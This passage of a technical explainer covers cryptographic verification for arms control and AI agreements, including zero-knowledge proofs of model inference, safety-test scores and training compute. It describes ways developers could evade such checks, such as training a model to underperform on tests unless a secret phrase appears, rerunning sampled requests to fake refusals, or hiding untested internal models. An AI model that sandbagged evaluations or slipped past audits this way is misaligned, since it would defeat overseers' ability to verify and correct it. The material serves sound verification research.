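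The arithmetic also holds only if the inspectors choose which sites to inspect. Philippe and colleagues expect that North Korea might prefer to set the order itself and start with sites that are already known. It could then leave the false entries until last, and every earlier inspection would build unwarranted confidence in its declaration.

The calculation fails for items that were never on the list. Suppose the state truthfully declares 500 missiles but hides another 50 in a tunnel. Every entry on the list is true, so $f$ is 0, and the inspectors have no chance of finding a false one even if they check all 500.

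The North Korean grid has an entry for every point on the map, so a hidden site would be falsely recorded as an empty point rather than left off the list. Inspectors could in principle select that point for a visit. But 18 random visits among 151,200 points would have a 1 in 8,400 chance of hitting a single hidden site, and each visit would mean searching about a square mile.

Philippe and colleagues rely on outside evidence instead. If American intelligence suspects a site, the United States gives North Korea the coordinates, and North Korea opens the entry for that point. A declared site can wait for its normal inspection, but an undeclared one triggers a special inspection. The commitment prevents North Korea from adding the site after hearing the accusation. Philippe and colleagues argue that this risk of exposure gives a state an interest in declaring everything from the outset. The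 strength of that incentive depends on how good the other side's intelligence is and whether the state would let inspectors in.

The number of challenges also has to be limited. Each answer shows whether the state has declared a site at a given location, so a country that could ask about as many locations as it liked would eventually get the map that the escrow was supposed to protect. Asking also puts the challenger at a disadvantage, because it reveals what its satellites have noticed.

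### Proving the total without opening the entries

Checking a few entries of the four-site list doesn't show that they add up to at most 75. The state could show this with a zero-knowledge proof, and it could make the proof alone because it knows every entry. It would prove three things together:

1. It knows four entries and four random numbers that hash to the root 218.
2. No entry is negative, so a fictitious site can't cancel out a real one.
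3. The entries add up to at most 75.

Since the proof covers the whole tree, the state can't leave a listed site out of the sum. Inspectors would still have to visit sites to find out whether the entries are true, but they would no longer need to see the whole list to check the ceiling. If a limit applies to two countries together, each could also commit to its own total, and they could combine the commitments.

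Cryptocurrency exchanges already use similar proofs to show that their customers' balances add up to a stated total. Any customer can check that the tree includes their own balance, so an exchange that leaves people out risks complaints. Arms inspectors have no equivalent check, because nobody outside the government knows which warheads should be listed.

Perry and Zhukov's arms control prototype comes close, but it doesn't prove the total number of warheads. Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of committed records of its movements, repairs and eventual dismantlement. With each new record, the owner sends a zero-knowledge proof (a zkSNARK) that the change follows the treaty's rules. For example, a journey must take a plausible time, and a dismantlement must happen at a designated site. The other country can later ask to see selected fields. None of the rules limits the number of warheads,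 and the system is designed to hide that number until enough records have been opened.

A proof took about 33 minutes to make, after four minutes of preparation, and 23 milliseconds to check. At 10,000 updates a day, the rate Perry and Zhukov use to calculate storage, a country would need about 260 machines like the one in their test running around the clock, which a government could afford. A proof of the total would have to cover the whole inventory instead of two consecutive records, but a country might need only one per reporting period. A hash function designed for such proofs could also save a great deal of computing. Perry and Zhukov cite one that needs over 200 times fewer steps than SHA-256.

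Their colleagues demonstrated a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. It used invented records, though retired officials helped make the rules realistic. In actual use, the data would come from the two countries' own warhead databases. Perry and Zhukov argue that governments keep these accurate because losing track of a warhead is dangerous and maintaining a second, fake database is costly. That is a good reason to trust the internal records, but a government could still omit some rows when it exports them.

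The proof system they chose, Groth16, also has two weaknesses common among zkSNARKs: it needs a trusted set-up and relies on elliptic curves.

### Silos and data centres

A state can avoid much of the problem of undeclared items by limiting something it can't hide. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how a state could limit its silo-based missiles without a treaty partner. The state would make a cryptographically protected declaration about its silos and let a public source of random numbers select some of them. It would then show that those silos were empty while satellites took pictures. If 10 of 100 supposedly empty silos held missiles, opening ten at random would reveal at least one missile 67% of the time. Foreign governments can find the silos from space, so the state has little chance of leaving one off the list undetected. Missiles on trucks would need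 a different method.

Recent proposals for AI agreements also depend on knowing which chips and projects exist. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training, with compliance verified by tracking AI chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggests audit trails that are hard to falsify, possibly using cryptography. It also suggests protecting whistleblowers, who could reveal a project that the audit trail leaves out. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats proofs as one of three complementary approaches, alongside oversight and infrastructure.

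An escrow would be easy to adapt to chips. A developer could commit to a list of its data centres and the serial numbers of the chips in each, then reveal the entries an auditor picked. This would stop the developer from changing the list before a visit, but not from leaving out a data centre. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims among the main challenges of verifying AI agreements. A developer can prove that it owns a chip by showing it to an auditor, but it can't prove in this way that it owns no others.

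New START's closest safeguard against undeclared missiles was the notice from Russia's Votkinsk factory, which recorded each missile before it left the plant. Chip makers' sales records could do the same for AI chips if the makers reported every sale and someone tracked resales. Finding computation that those records miss is a problem for a compute cap in particular.

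## Proving which hidden model gave an answer

A list of data centres and chips shows how much computing a developer can do, but not which AI models it runs. Suppose an agreement lets developers offer only models that have passed a safety test, and an auditor sends a question to a developer's service. The answer could come from the model that passed, a cheaper substitute, or a newer model that nobody outside the developer has tested. The auditor can't run the approved model herself and compare the answers, because the developer keeps the weights secret.

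In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype for proving in zero knowledge that a reply came from a particular set of weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements", or rules on how fast AI may be developed. Neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy the system yet, according to Сизов's *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (2026).

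### Commit, run, prove

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through dozens of layers, which multiply them by matrices of weights. The model then scores every possible next token. Greedy decoding picks the highest-scoring token. Many services instead use sampling, which picks at random but favours tokens with high scores.

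FlashProve works in three steps:

1. The provider commits to the weights. It treats them as points on curves, calculates many further points on the same curves, and hashes the results into a tree like the one for the sealed missile list. The further points (a Reed–Solomon code) make tampering easy to spot, because changing even one weight moves most of the points on its curve.
2. The provider runs the model and sends the customer the reply.
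3. Later, the provider feeds the stored prompt and reply through the model again. It records what goes into and comes out of each layer, and proves that every layer did its arithmetic correctly with the committed weights.

The third step can handle many requests together, and a GPU can process all the tokens of a finished text at once. Each proof uses about 2,000 sum-checks, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*. The sum-check, a protocol from 1992, lets a verifier check a large sum without adding it up.

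### Checking a product without redoing it

Suppose a layer receives two tokens, each represented by two numbers. They form the rows of $X$, and the layer multiplies them by a weight matrix $W$:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y=XW=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The provider claims that $Y$ is the product, and both sides again calculate modulo 1009.

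1. The verifier picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5. She blends the rows of $Y$ by adding $1-3$ times the first to 3 times the second, and then blends the two resulting numbers with $1-5$ and 5. This gives 166.
2. The provider blends the rows of $X$ in the same way, which gives 7 and 8, and the columns of $W$, which gives 10 and 12. If $Y$ is right, $7\times10 + 8\times12$ must also be 166.
3. To prove this, the provider takes the line through 7 and 8, $f(t) = 7+t$, and the line through 10 and 12, $g(t) = 10+2t$. It multiplies them and sends the verifier the curve $h(t) = 70 + 24t + 2t^2$.
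4. The verifier checks that $h(0) + h(1) = 70 + 96 = 166$. She then picks a random $t$, say 4, and calculates $h(4) = 198$. It remains to check that $f(4) = 11$ and $g(4) = 18$, whose product is 198.

The 18 is a blend of all the weights, so the provider proves that it matches the commitment. The 11 is a blend of the layer's inputs, which are the previous layer's outputs, so it becomes the starting number for that layer's proof, as 166 was for this one. The process repeats backwards through the model until it reaches the prompt, which the verifier knows.

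If the provider claims 51 instead of 50 in the corner of $Y$, the verifier's blend becomes 181. The true curve doesn't add up to 181, so the provider has to send a different one. As in Prio's check of a hidden bit, the false curve then has at most a 2 in 1009 chance of passing the check at a random $t$. A wrong $Y$ could also blend to the right number by luck, but the chance of that is about as small. Real systems make both chances much smaller by using a far larger range of random numbers.

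The sum-check saves nothing for 2×2 matrices. Multiplying two 4,096×4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, but the sum-check needs only 12 rounds, one for each doubling of the size, and in each round the provider sends the three coefficients of a curve. The provider's extra work is also small compared with the multiplication itself.

Without masking, the curves and the blended weights would gradually reveal $W$, because each proof would give the verifier new equations about it. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system that doesn't mask them and estimates that about 20,000 proofs would give away a secret model. FlashProve masks the curves and weights with random numbers, but the provider must still make a new commitment after at most 688,127 batches of requests.

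### Rounding and softmax

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, which is easier to prove than the small steps between the multiplications.

One of them is rounding. A product like 166 may be too large for the next layer, so the model might divide it by 16 and keep only the quotient, 10, dropping the remainder, 6. The provider can supply both numbers and prove that $16 \times 10 + 6 = 166$. But it could also claim a quotient of 641 with no remainder, because $16 \times 641 = 10{,}256$, which equals 166 modulo 1009. The next layer would then receive 641 instead of 10. To prevent this, the provider must also prove that the quotient and remainder are small. Solberg uses a modulus of about $2^{31}$ to make the arithmetic fast, and a single entry of a matrix product can reach $2^{29}$, so every step needs a proven bound.

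Softmax is worse. When a model decides how much attention to pay to each earlier token, it turns the tokens' scores $s_i$ into shares that add up to 1:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Exponentials can't be written as a short formula using only modular addition and multiplication. Instead, the provider usually proves that every input-output pair it used appears in a public table of inputs and rounded outputs. One lookup takes little computation, but Solberg counts about 700 billion lookups, or roughly 43 million per token, for a text of 16,384 tokens in a model with 32 billion parameters.

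Ordinary inference also uses floating-point arithmetic, where the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 again, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. The order on a GPU depends on the software and on how many requests it is handling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial models can give different answers to the same prompt even with greedy decoding. One different token can change the rest of the reply.

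FlashProve and Sable avoid this by replacing the model with an integer version in which every rounding step has exactly one correct result. They prove the output of that version, which differs slightly from the model customers normally use.

### What FlashProve's numbers mean

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only part of the model, about 17 billion parameters. The proving work grows with the number of parameters in use, and the program loads the weights into the GPU a few layers at a time. One H100 GPU is therefore enough, in a machine with about 290 gigabytes of memory.

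The figures come from the project's own measurements, as reported in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026).

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Making the commitment | 39 minutes, for about 16 million requests |
| Proving 24 requests together | 111 tokens per second |
| Proving one request alone | 17 tokens per second |
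| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | 72 times across runs, 94 times at the heaviest load |

The speed of 111 tokens per second counts every token the model reads, including the prompt. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, explains that under the default policy a proof checks only the token that greedy decoding would pick after a window of up to 1,024 tokens. A batch of 24 takes about 221 seconds, so the GPU certifies one new token roughly every nine seconds. An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard than being the model's top choice.

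FlashProve doesn't check sampling, so if a model gives two words almost equal scores, the provider can choose whichever suits it. A provider could also cut off the end of a reply, and the rest would still pass as a complete reply. Its limit of 1,024 tokens, a page or two of text, rules out most work with documents or code.

The integer version has a drawback too, because its top choice of token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of Wikipedia text and 9.4% in another. If such differences were independent, the two versions would give the same 20-token answer only about a quarter of the time at the lower rate. Even an honest provider that answers with the 16-bit model and tries to prove the reply afterwards will therefore often fail, so it would have to answer with the integer version from the start.

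That may be acceptable, because an answer worded differently isn't necessarily worse. Solberg's integer versions of two Qwen3 models score within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and within 1.7 on a set of school mathematics problems. FlashProve has no comparable results on full tests.

### Proved protocol, tested code

Anthropic's team wrote computer-checked proofs in the language Lean that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. Anthropic's model Claude helped build the system, and the team wanted the proofs because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

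The guarantee covers the protocol as written in Lean. The team doesn't promise that this version, the paper describing the protocol and the programs people run all match. Pogorelec reports that the release includes two verifiers, a fast one in C++ and a slow one in Lean. They agreed on every test proof. An auditor who doubts the C++ program can use the Lean one, but someone still has to read the Lean statements to confirm that they express what the auditor wants to know.

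The prover's code has not been formally verified, which is mainly a risk for the developer. A faulty prover can't make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it can leak weights. For example, if it used the same random mask for two secret numbers, anyone could subtract one masked number from the other and learn the difference between the secrets. A developer with a valuable model would want to check the code carefully before publishing any proofs.

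FlashProve's security depends on the hash function BLAKE2, so the attacks on elliptic curves and lattices described earlier don't affect it. Its predecessor zkLLM gets short proofs from a commitment scheme that uses elliptic curves.

### Two years of faster proofs

zkLLM (2024) proved replies from models with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes each. zkGPT (2025) needed about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. As late as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described proofs as thousands of times slower than inference. The only earlier proof of Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, Constantin reports, so FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster.

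Several other systems appeared in 2026. DeepProve proves every token a model generates in reply to a prompt. In August, the start-up Attestable announced a system that handles texts of up to 16,000 tokens. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable calls its benchmarks alpha results and has released nothing that would let others repeat them. FlashProve and Sable are open source.

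| System | Model | Reported speed | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | Up to 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes per reply | Yes |
| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds on a CPU | Yes |
| Attestable, August 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens per second on one H100 | Yes |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Maverick, 400 billion (17 billion in use) | 111 tokens per second on one H100 | Yes |
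| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 44 tokens per second on one RTX PRO 6000 | No |

Sable is slower per token than FlashProve, but it runs twice as many parameters for each token and proves more about the reply. A single proof covers every generated token, the point where the reply stops and, if the service uses sampling, the random choices. The customer contributes to the random seed, so the provider can't pick a convenient one. Sable's proofs are much larger than FlashProve's, at roughly 110 to 500 megabytes, and they suit only models whose weights are already public.

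Solberg reports an overhead of 41 to 50 times ordinary inference. This is not directly comparable with FlashProve's 72 to 94 times, because Solberg measured against his own engine for the integer model, while Anthropic measured against vLLM, a widely used program that runs the model in its usual number format. By either measure, the overhead is now tens of times ordinary inference. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a workshop about verifying AI, calls real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

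### Opening a random part of the computation

A provider can avoid most of the work of proving a computation by proving only a random part of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to a record of the whole computation in a hash tree. The verifier then picks random paths through the record, and the provider opens the entries along them. On models including Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, this cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds.

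As with the missile lists, sampling catches large-scale cheating far better than small changes. A provider that secretly runs a cheaper model gets nearly every step wrong, but a hundred checks have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching a provider that runs the right model and falsifies one step in a million.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a project unconnected with Anthropic, combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs. The provider runs its ordinary model in floating point, and the method allows for a proven amount of rounding error in each step it checks. If half of the computation is bad, the probability that 105 random checks all miss it is $2^{-105}$. The provider derives the random choice of checks by hashing its own data, so it could retry in private until the checks missed everything bad. Even with $2^{64}$ attempts, its chance of success would be only about $2^{-41}$.

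But the default setting tolerates any share of bad computation below one half. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 691 checks instead of 105 and makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work. Song also describes a trick that blanks out the model's internal record of the prompt after the first few layers. He estimates that it could save about 70% of the work of processing the prompt while only about 4% of the computation counted as bad. He leaves such tricks out of scope because no ordinary provider uses them, but a developer trying to evade a treaty might. The method also still takes a lot of computation. With 153 checks, a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

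Sampling is a reasonable way to catch a company that saves money by swapping models. It is much less suitable for a safety test, where a developer would willingly run the full computation and then change the result. If a model reasons for 1,000 tokens and ends with the answer C, changing it to B falsifies only one token in 1,001. A sample could easily miss that token, so a test score needs a proof of the whole computation.

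### Proving a score on a safety test

FlashProve proves single replies, but a developer could use a set of them to prove that its secret model scored above an agreed threshold:

1. The developer publishes the commitment to its weights.
2. Only then does the evaluator release the questions, so that the developer can't train the model on them. The parties have already agreed on the exact wording of the prompts and the marking scheme.
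3. The developer runs the model on every question and proves every answer.
4. The evaluator checks each proof against the same commitment, marks the answers and counts the correct ones. A missing answer counts as wrong.

Rival developers bound by the same threshold can each do this alone, without any joint computation.

The default policy suits multiple-choice tests, because the answer is a single token. A test of 10,000 questions, each up to 1,024 tokens long, would fill 417 batches of 24. At 221 to 226 seconds per batch, one H100 would finish in about 26 hours. At a rental price of $3 an hour, the proofs would cost about $80. They would take up 188 gigabytes, and an evaluator who checked 24 at a time, one per CPU thread, could finish in about two and a half hours, given enough memory. Proofs for a larger model would cost more, but any developer that can train one could easily afford them.

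Many safety tests need longer answers. If each of the 10,000 answers took 20,000 tokens of reasoning, proving them at the same speed would take one GPU three weeks. It might take twice that, since attention accounts for about half of Sable's work at 16,384 tokens. That would still be affordable, but FlashProve can't handle texts that long, and tests in which a model uses tools or works for hours would produce even longer ones.

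The evaluator sees all the answers in this procedure. If the questions concern weapons, both sides may prefer to reveal only whether the model passed. Let $b_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ matches the marking scheme and 0 otherwise. The developer would then have to prove, without showing the answers, that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} b_i \ge T.$$

The counting is easy, but proving in zero knowledge that each hidden answer has a valid proof is harder, because it requires running the verifier inside another proof. Solberg has built the first component of such a system for Sable. Based on his figures, the hashing alone would add about 12 seconds of proving time per answer.

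An enclave could run the same test at nearly normal speed and reveal only the result, if both sides trusted its maker.

### What a proved score supports

Test scores can be good evidence that a model has an ability, since it must find the right answers to score well, but they are poor evidence that it lacks one. If the agreement requires models to score below 20% on questions about making pathogens, a developer could train its model to answer badly unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. The proofs would be valid, but the model would still have the knowledge. Evaluators usually try to draw out hidden abilities by rewording prompts or training the model further, which they can't do with a fixed list of questions and proved answers.

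In tests of behaviour, such as whether a model refuses dangerous requests, sampling lets the developer rerun a request until the model gives the desired answer. If a model refuses 90% of the time, a developer who runs each request up to three times can show a refusal for 99.9% of them. Greedy decoding prevents this but tests the model in a mode that customers may never use. Letting the evaluator help choose the sampling seed, as in Sable, is a better solution.

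A model can pass every test and still fail in use. If it refuses all of 10,000 dangerous requests drawn at random from some population, its true failure rate on that population is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. At 10 million such requests a day, that allows up to 3,000 failures. The bound also holds only for requests drawn at random, while people who want the model to misbehave search for requests that work, and no list prepared in advance will contain them all.

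The proof also covers only the weights. The service that customers use may add hidden instructions, web access or filters, any of which can make it safer or more dangerous than the tested model. A commitment does not show how the weights were produced either; showing that would require a proof of training.

Finally, the developer may be using other models. Proving all its replies to customers would take 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as producing them. Spot checks would take far less. The developer could commit to a daily log of its replies, each linked to the customer's copy, and then prove the ones an auditor picks at random. If 1% of the replies came from an untested model, 500 picks would have about a 99% chance of revealing it. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add 7 to 9% to the developer's GPU time.

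This works for replies that customers receive, because they can complain if their conversations are missing from the log. A developer's own staff and automated agents may use a more capable model that never answers an outsider, and nobody outside would know if those conversations were missing. Razzaq lists a related use that Anthropic has in mind, which is to let regulators confirm that hardware is serving inference. But proved replies could account for just part of a declared chip's time, and the rest could go into training the next model.

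## Proving how a hidden model was trained

A proof that a reply came from certain weights does not show how the developer produced those weights. The developer may have trained them for twice as long as an agreement allows, or on data it promised not to use. Laws that use training compute to identify powerful models face a similar problem. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of about $10^{25}$ operations but relies on developers to report their own totals.

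*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to check a training run without seeing the model, its design or its data. The trainer commits to a plan, publishes hashes of its work as it goes, and later proves that randomly chosen parts of the work followed the plan. Most of the system has been designed but not built.

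### Why training is harder to prove than inference

When a language model reads a token, it performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about four more. For a dense model, which uses all its $N$ parameters for every token, training on $D$ tokens therefore takes about

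$$C \approx 6ND$$

operations. With $4\times10^{11}$ parameters and $1.5\times10^{13}$ tokens, $C$ is $3.6\times10^{25}$, close to the $3.8\times10^{25}$ that Meta reported for its largest Llama 3.1 model.

Training triples the arithmetic that a proof must cover, but it also creates bigger problems. A company that serves a model can commit to its weights once and use that commitment for millions of replies, but each training step, in which the model learns from one batch of text, starts from the previous step's weights and produces new ones. The proof must also cover random choices, such as the order of the data, and the running averages kept for each weight. Allen and colleagues add that conversion to small whole numbers, which most proof systems need, works less well for training than for inference.

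The first practical proofs of training, from 2023, covered a statistical model with about 1,000 parameters. Kaizen (2024) covered neural networks and combined the proofs of successive training steps. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen needed 882 seconds per step on VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a step-by-step proof of 150 passes through VGG-11's training data would take 118,671 hours, or 13.5 years.

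Newer systems can prove a low-compute form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) measured one of these systems, VeriLoRA, on a model with 7 billion parameters. Proving one training step on 2,048 tokens took 253 seconds, about 11,000 times as long as the step itself. With 64 tokens, proving took about 5,000 times as long as the step. For a similar system that proves inference, proving one layer took 249 to 341 times as long as running it.

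LoRA training is also easier to prove than training from scratch because it keeps the original model's weights fixed. Xia and colleagues found that opening the commitment to these weights took about 11.5 seconds regardless of the text's length.

### What it costs to check a sample

Suppose the run of $3.6\times10^{25}$ operations has 100,000 steps. If proving a step takes 100 times as much compute as running it, proving 1,000 steps, or 1% of them, takes as much compute as the whole run. But the auditor may not need that many. By the same arithmetic as for the missile lists, if 1% of the steps are false, 300 random checks find at least one with a probability of $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. This probability doesn't depend on the number of steps, so 300 checks add proportionally less compute to a run with more steps. The table below gives the compute needed for the proofs as a multiple of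 the training compute.

| Proving overhead | 1,000 steps (1% of the run) | 300 steps | One step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.001 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 15 | 0.05 |
| 11,000 | 110 | 33 | 0.11 |

Even 300 checks are impractical at the overheads measured for LoRA, and they would have only a 0.3% chance of finding a single false step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept that limit on detection and try to reduce the overhead by also sampling within each step.

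### A plan, a record and a tap on the network

Their procedure works like this:

1. The trainer writes an exact specification of a training step, including the layers, the number format, the order of additions and the rule that picks the data. It keeps the specification secret but publishes its hash, along with the roots of hash trees over the dataset and the starting weights.
2. The auditor commits to a secret random number.
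3. During the run, the trainer's GPUs hash six arrays of numbers per layer at every step, and the trainer publishes the hashes as a chain. A device that the auditor has attached to the cables between the machines hashes the traffic.
4. The auditor signs the last link of the chain, which freezes the record, and then reveals the random number. It determines which steps, layers and entries the trainer must prove.
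5. The trainer runs those parts again and proves in zero knowledge that the results match the specification, the published hashes and, where the data travelled between machines, the auditor's hashes.

If the trainer knew the random number early, it could put every false step where the auditor wouldn't look. The trainer makes every hash except the network tap's, so without the tap it could invent a consistent record of a modest training run while its machines did something else. But the tap can't capture traffic between GPUs inside one machine. Until suitable taps exist, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would accept network cards that sign statements about their own software, although the auditor would then have to trust the cards' maker.

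Rerunning a training step is useful only if it gives exactly the same numbers, so the GPUs have to do their additions in a fixed order. When the team trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 GPUs, this slowed training by 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% with texts of 8,192. Large runs also split individual matrices across the GPUs in a machine, and there the existing fixed-order settings cut communication speed by 64% to 89%. The team proposes to write new software for this case.

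The trainer also needs the old weights. One copy of a 405-billion-parameter model takes up 810 gigabytes, so saving a copy for each of the last 100 steps takes 81 terabytes, and saving one for all 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes. The auditor must therefore challenge a step before the trainer deletes the weights from that step, or let the trainer recalculate them from an earlier saved copy. If the trainer can't produce them, it fails the check.

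### Proving the arithmetic that the chips really did

FlashProve avoids rounding problems by running an integer version of the model. Anyone who trained a model this way would end up with a different model, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove that the original floating-point operations were done correctly. Their proof splits each number into its sign, exponent and leading digits, and checks that the chip multiplied, added and rounded correctly. They estimate that each multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints, the elementary equations that a proof system checks.

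The sum-check doesn't work here because it requires exact arithmetic, and each rounding step breaks the equality it tests. The alternative is to check the entries of a matrix product individually. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, one such matrix product for 2,048 tokens has 33.5 million entries, each a sum of 16,384 products. A GPU calculates all the entries in a few milliseconds, but proving them would take 1,024 GPUs more than 13 hours at the proving speed the team assumes.

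The auditor picks 4,605 entries at random, so a "proof of a step" in this system covers only a sample of the step. Sampling cuts the proof time to about seven seconds. If 1% of the entries are false, the chance of missing all of them is about $10^{-20}$, but if only one entry is false, the chance of finding it is about 1 in 7,300.

### Three kinds of proof and their price

Before the main run, the trainer produces a genesis proof. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the trainer performs one full step on them and proves that step. This ties the specification to software that runs on the cluster. Step proofs then cover the challenges described above.

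The proofs that matter most for an agreement are ex-ante attestations, in which the trainer promises a limit in advance and every later proof enforces it. For a compute limit, each step proof carries a running total:

$$F(t) = F(t-1) + F_{\text{step}}(t), \qquad F(t) \le F_{\max}.$$

In the example, each step adds $3.6\times10^{20}$ operations. If the agreed maximum is $3.6\times10^{25}$, the trainer can't make a valid proof for step 100,001. Similar attestations could show that the trainer didn't use a certain type of training, or that a public filter flags no more than a set amount of the data as dangerous.

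For a run with a budget of $100 million, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the trainer's own costs at $2 million to $10 million, mostly for the fixed order of operations. They suggest this mix of proofs:

| What the trainer proves | Number | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 10,000 | $12 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forwards or backwards | 500 | $60 | $30,000 |
| Six layers in a row | 100 | $360 | $36,000 |
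| A full step | 10 | $14,000 | $140,000 |
| All | | | $326,000 |

If 1% of training steps were false, proving ten full steps would find a false one only about 10% of the time. The 10,000 small checks would expose a trainer whose false steps are wrong throughout, but could miss a trainer who altered a single operation in each false step. Proving 300 full steps would cost $4.2 million, and the team estimates that 500 to 1,000 would cost $7 million to $14 million.

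Even these estimates may be too low. They are based on steps of 2,048 tokens, but each step in the example handles 150 million. Most of the work in a sampled proof doesn't depend on that number, but the change to each weight is a sum of contributions from every token in the batch. Proving even one such sum would take far more work than estimated, unless the trainer also commits to partial sums and the auditor checks only a sample of them.

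Checking only the amount of compute is cheaper, at an estimated $15,000 to $25,000, because large false declarations are easy to detect. If the model is wider than declared, its hash tree has the wrong shape. If it has extra layers, the recorded gradients don't match the declared model. If the trainer uses twice the declared data, half the steps contain undeclared text, and seven random checks have a more than 99% chance of finding some. The network tap would reveal extra steps, since the machines exchange data at every step.

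### What nobody has built yet

The team measured only one of the main overheads in real training, the slowdown from the fixed order of operations. The prover and the network tap are still designs, and the tap would have to hash at least 400 gigabits per second. Nobody has yet worked out a stable way to match the bytes on the cable to the arrays in the specification.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and think a deployable prototype would take about three years. They think the riskiest problem is proving the backward pass in zero knowledge, which nobody has done for a full language model in floating-point arithmetic. Their first target is a model with a million parameters, 400,000 times smaller than the one in their cost estimates. If that fails for a fundamental reason, they would have to redesign the protocol.

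The design also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training spread over several data centres. Developers of the most capable models increasingly use all of these, so a system that handled only dense models trained in one building might already be out of date when it was introduced.

Faulty hardware also makes verification harder, because chips make errors without any warning about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A run of 10 million GPU-hours would contain 100 to 1,000 errors, which could affect up to 1% of the steps in the example. When an honest trainer repeats an affected step, it gets different numbers and can't match its own published hashes. The parties would have to excuse some mismatches, and a cheater could try to pass off deliberate changes as faults.

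### Certifying the finished model instead

Liang and colleagues avoid most of these problems by leaving the training steps out of the proof. In their system, zkLLMPoT, the auditor first chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text. As with a proved safety test, the trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then picks the test passages, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. The proof covers a single forward pass, so the computation it needs doesn't depend on the number of training steps.

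For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, proving reportedly takes 131 seconds on one GPU and checking takes less than half a second. These times are sums of separate benchmarks on synthetic values and cover only the main operations, so a complete proof could take longer.

Tan and colleagues also certify the finished model. They repeatedly nudge its weights and prove how much its errors on the training data change, because models whose errors change more tend to do worse on new data. For VGG-11 this took 89 minutes, compared with the 13.5 years needed to prove every training step. In their tests, the method also flagged models with hidden backdoors that ordinary accuracy tests missed.

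A certificate of this kind can support a claim about a model's quality, but it is weak evidence of how much compute went into training, because two models can reach the same score after very different amounts of training. A developer under a compute cap would also want its model to look less trained than it is, and it could add random noise to a copy of the weights before committing to that copy.

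### A witness on the trainer's own machine

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, check real training steps without proving them. After every update, their software fingerprints the weights by multiplying them by fixed random matrices and hashing the result. It also hashes the data and the training program's running averages, and links these records in a signed chain. It then reruns about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, on the trainer's hardware and compares the results.

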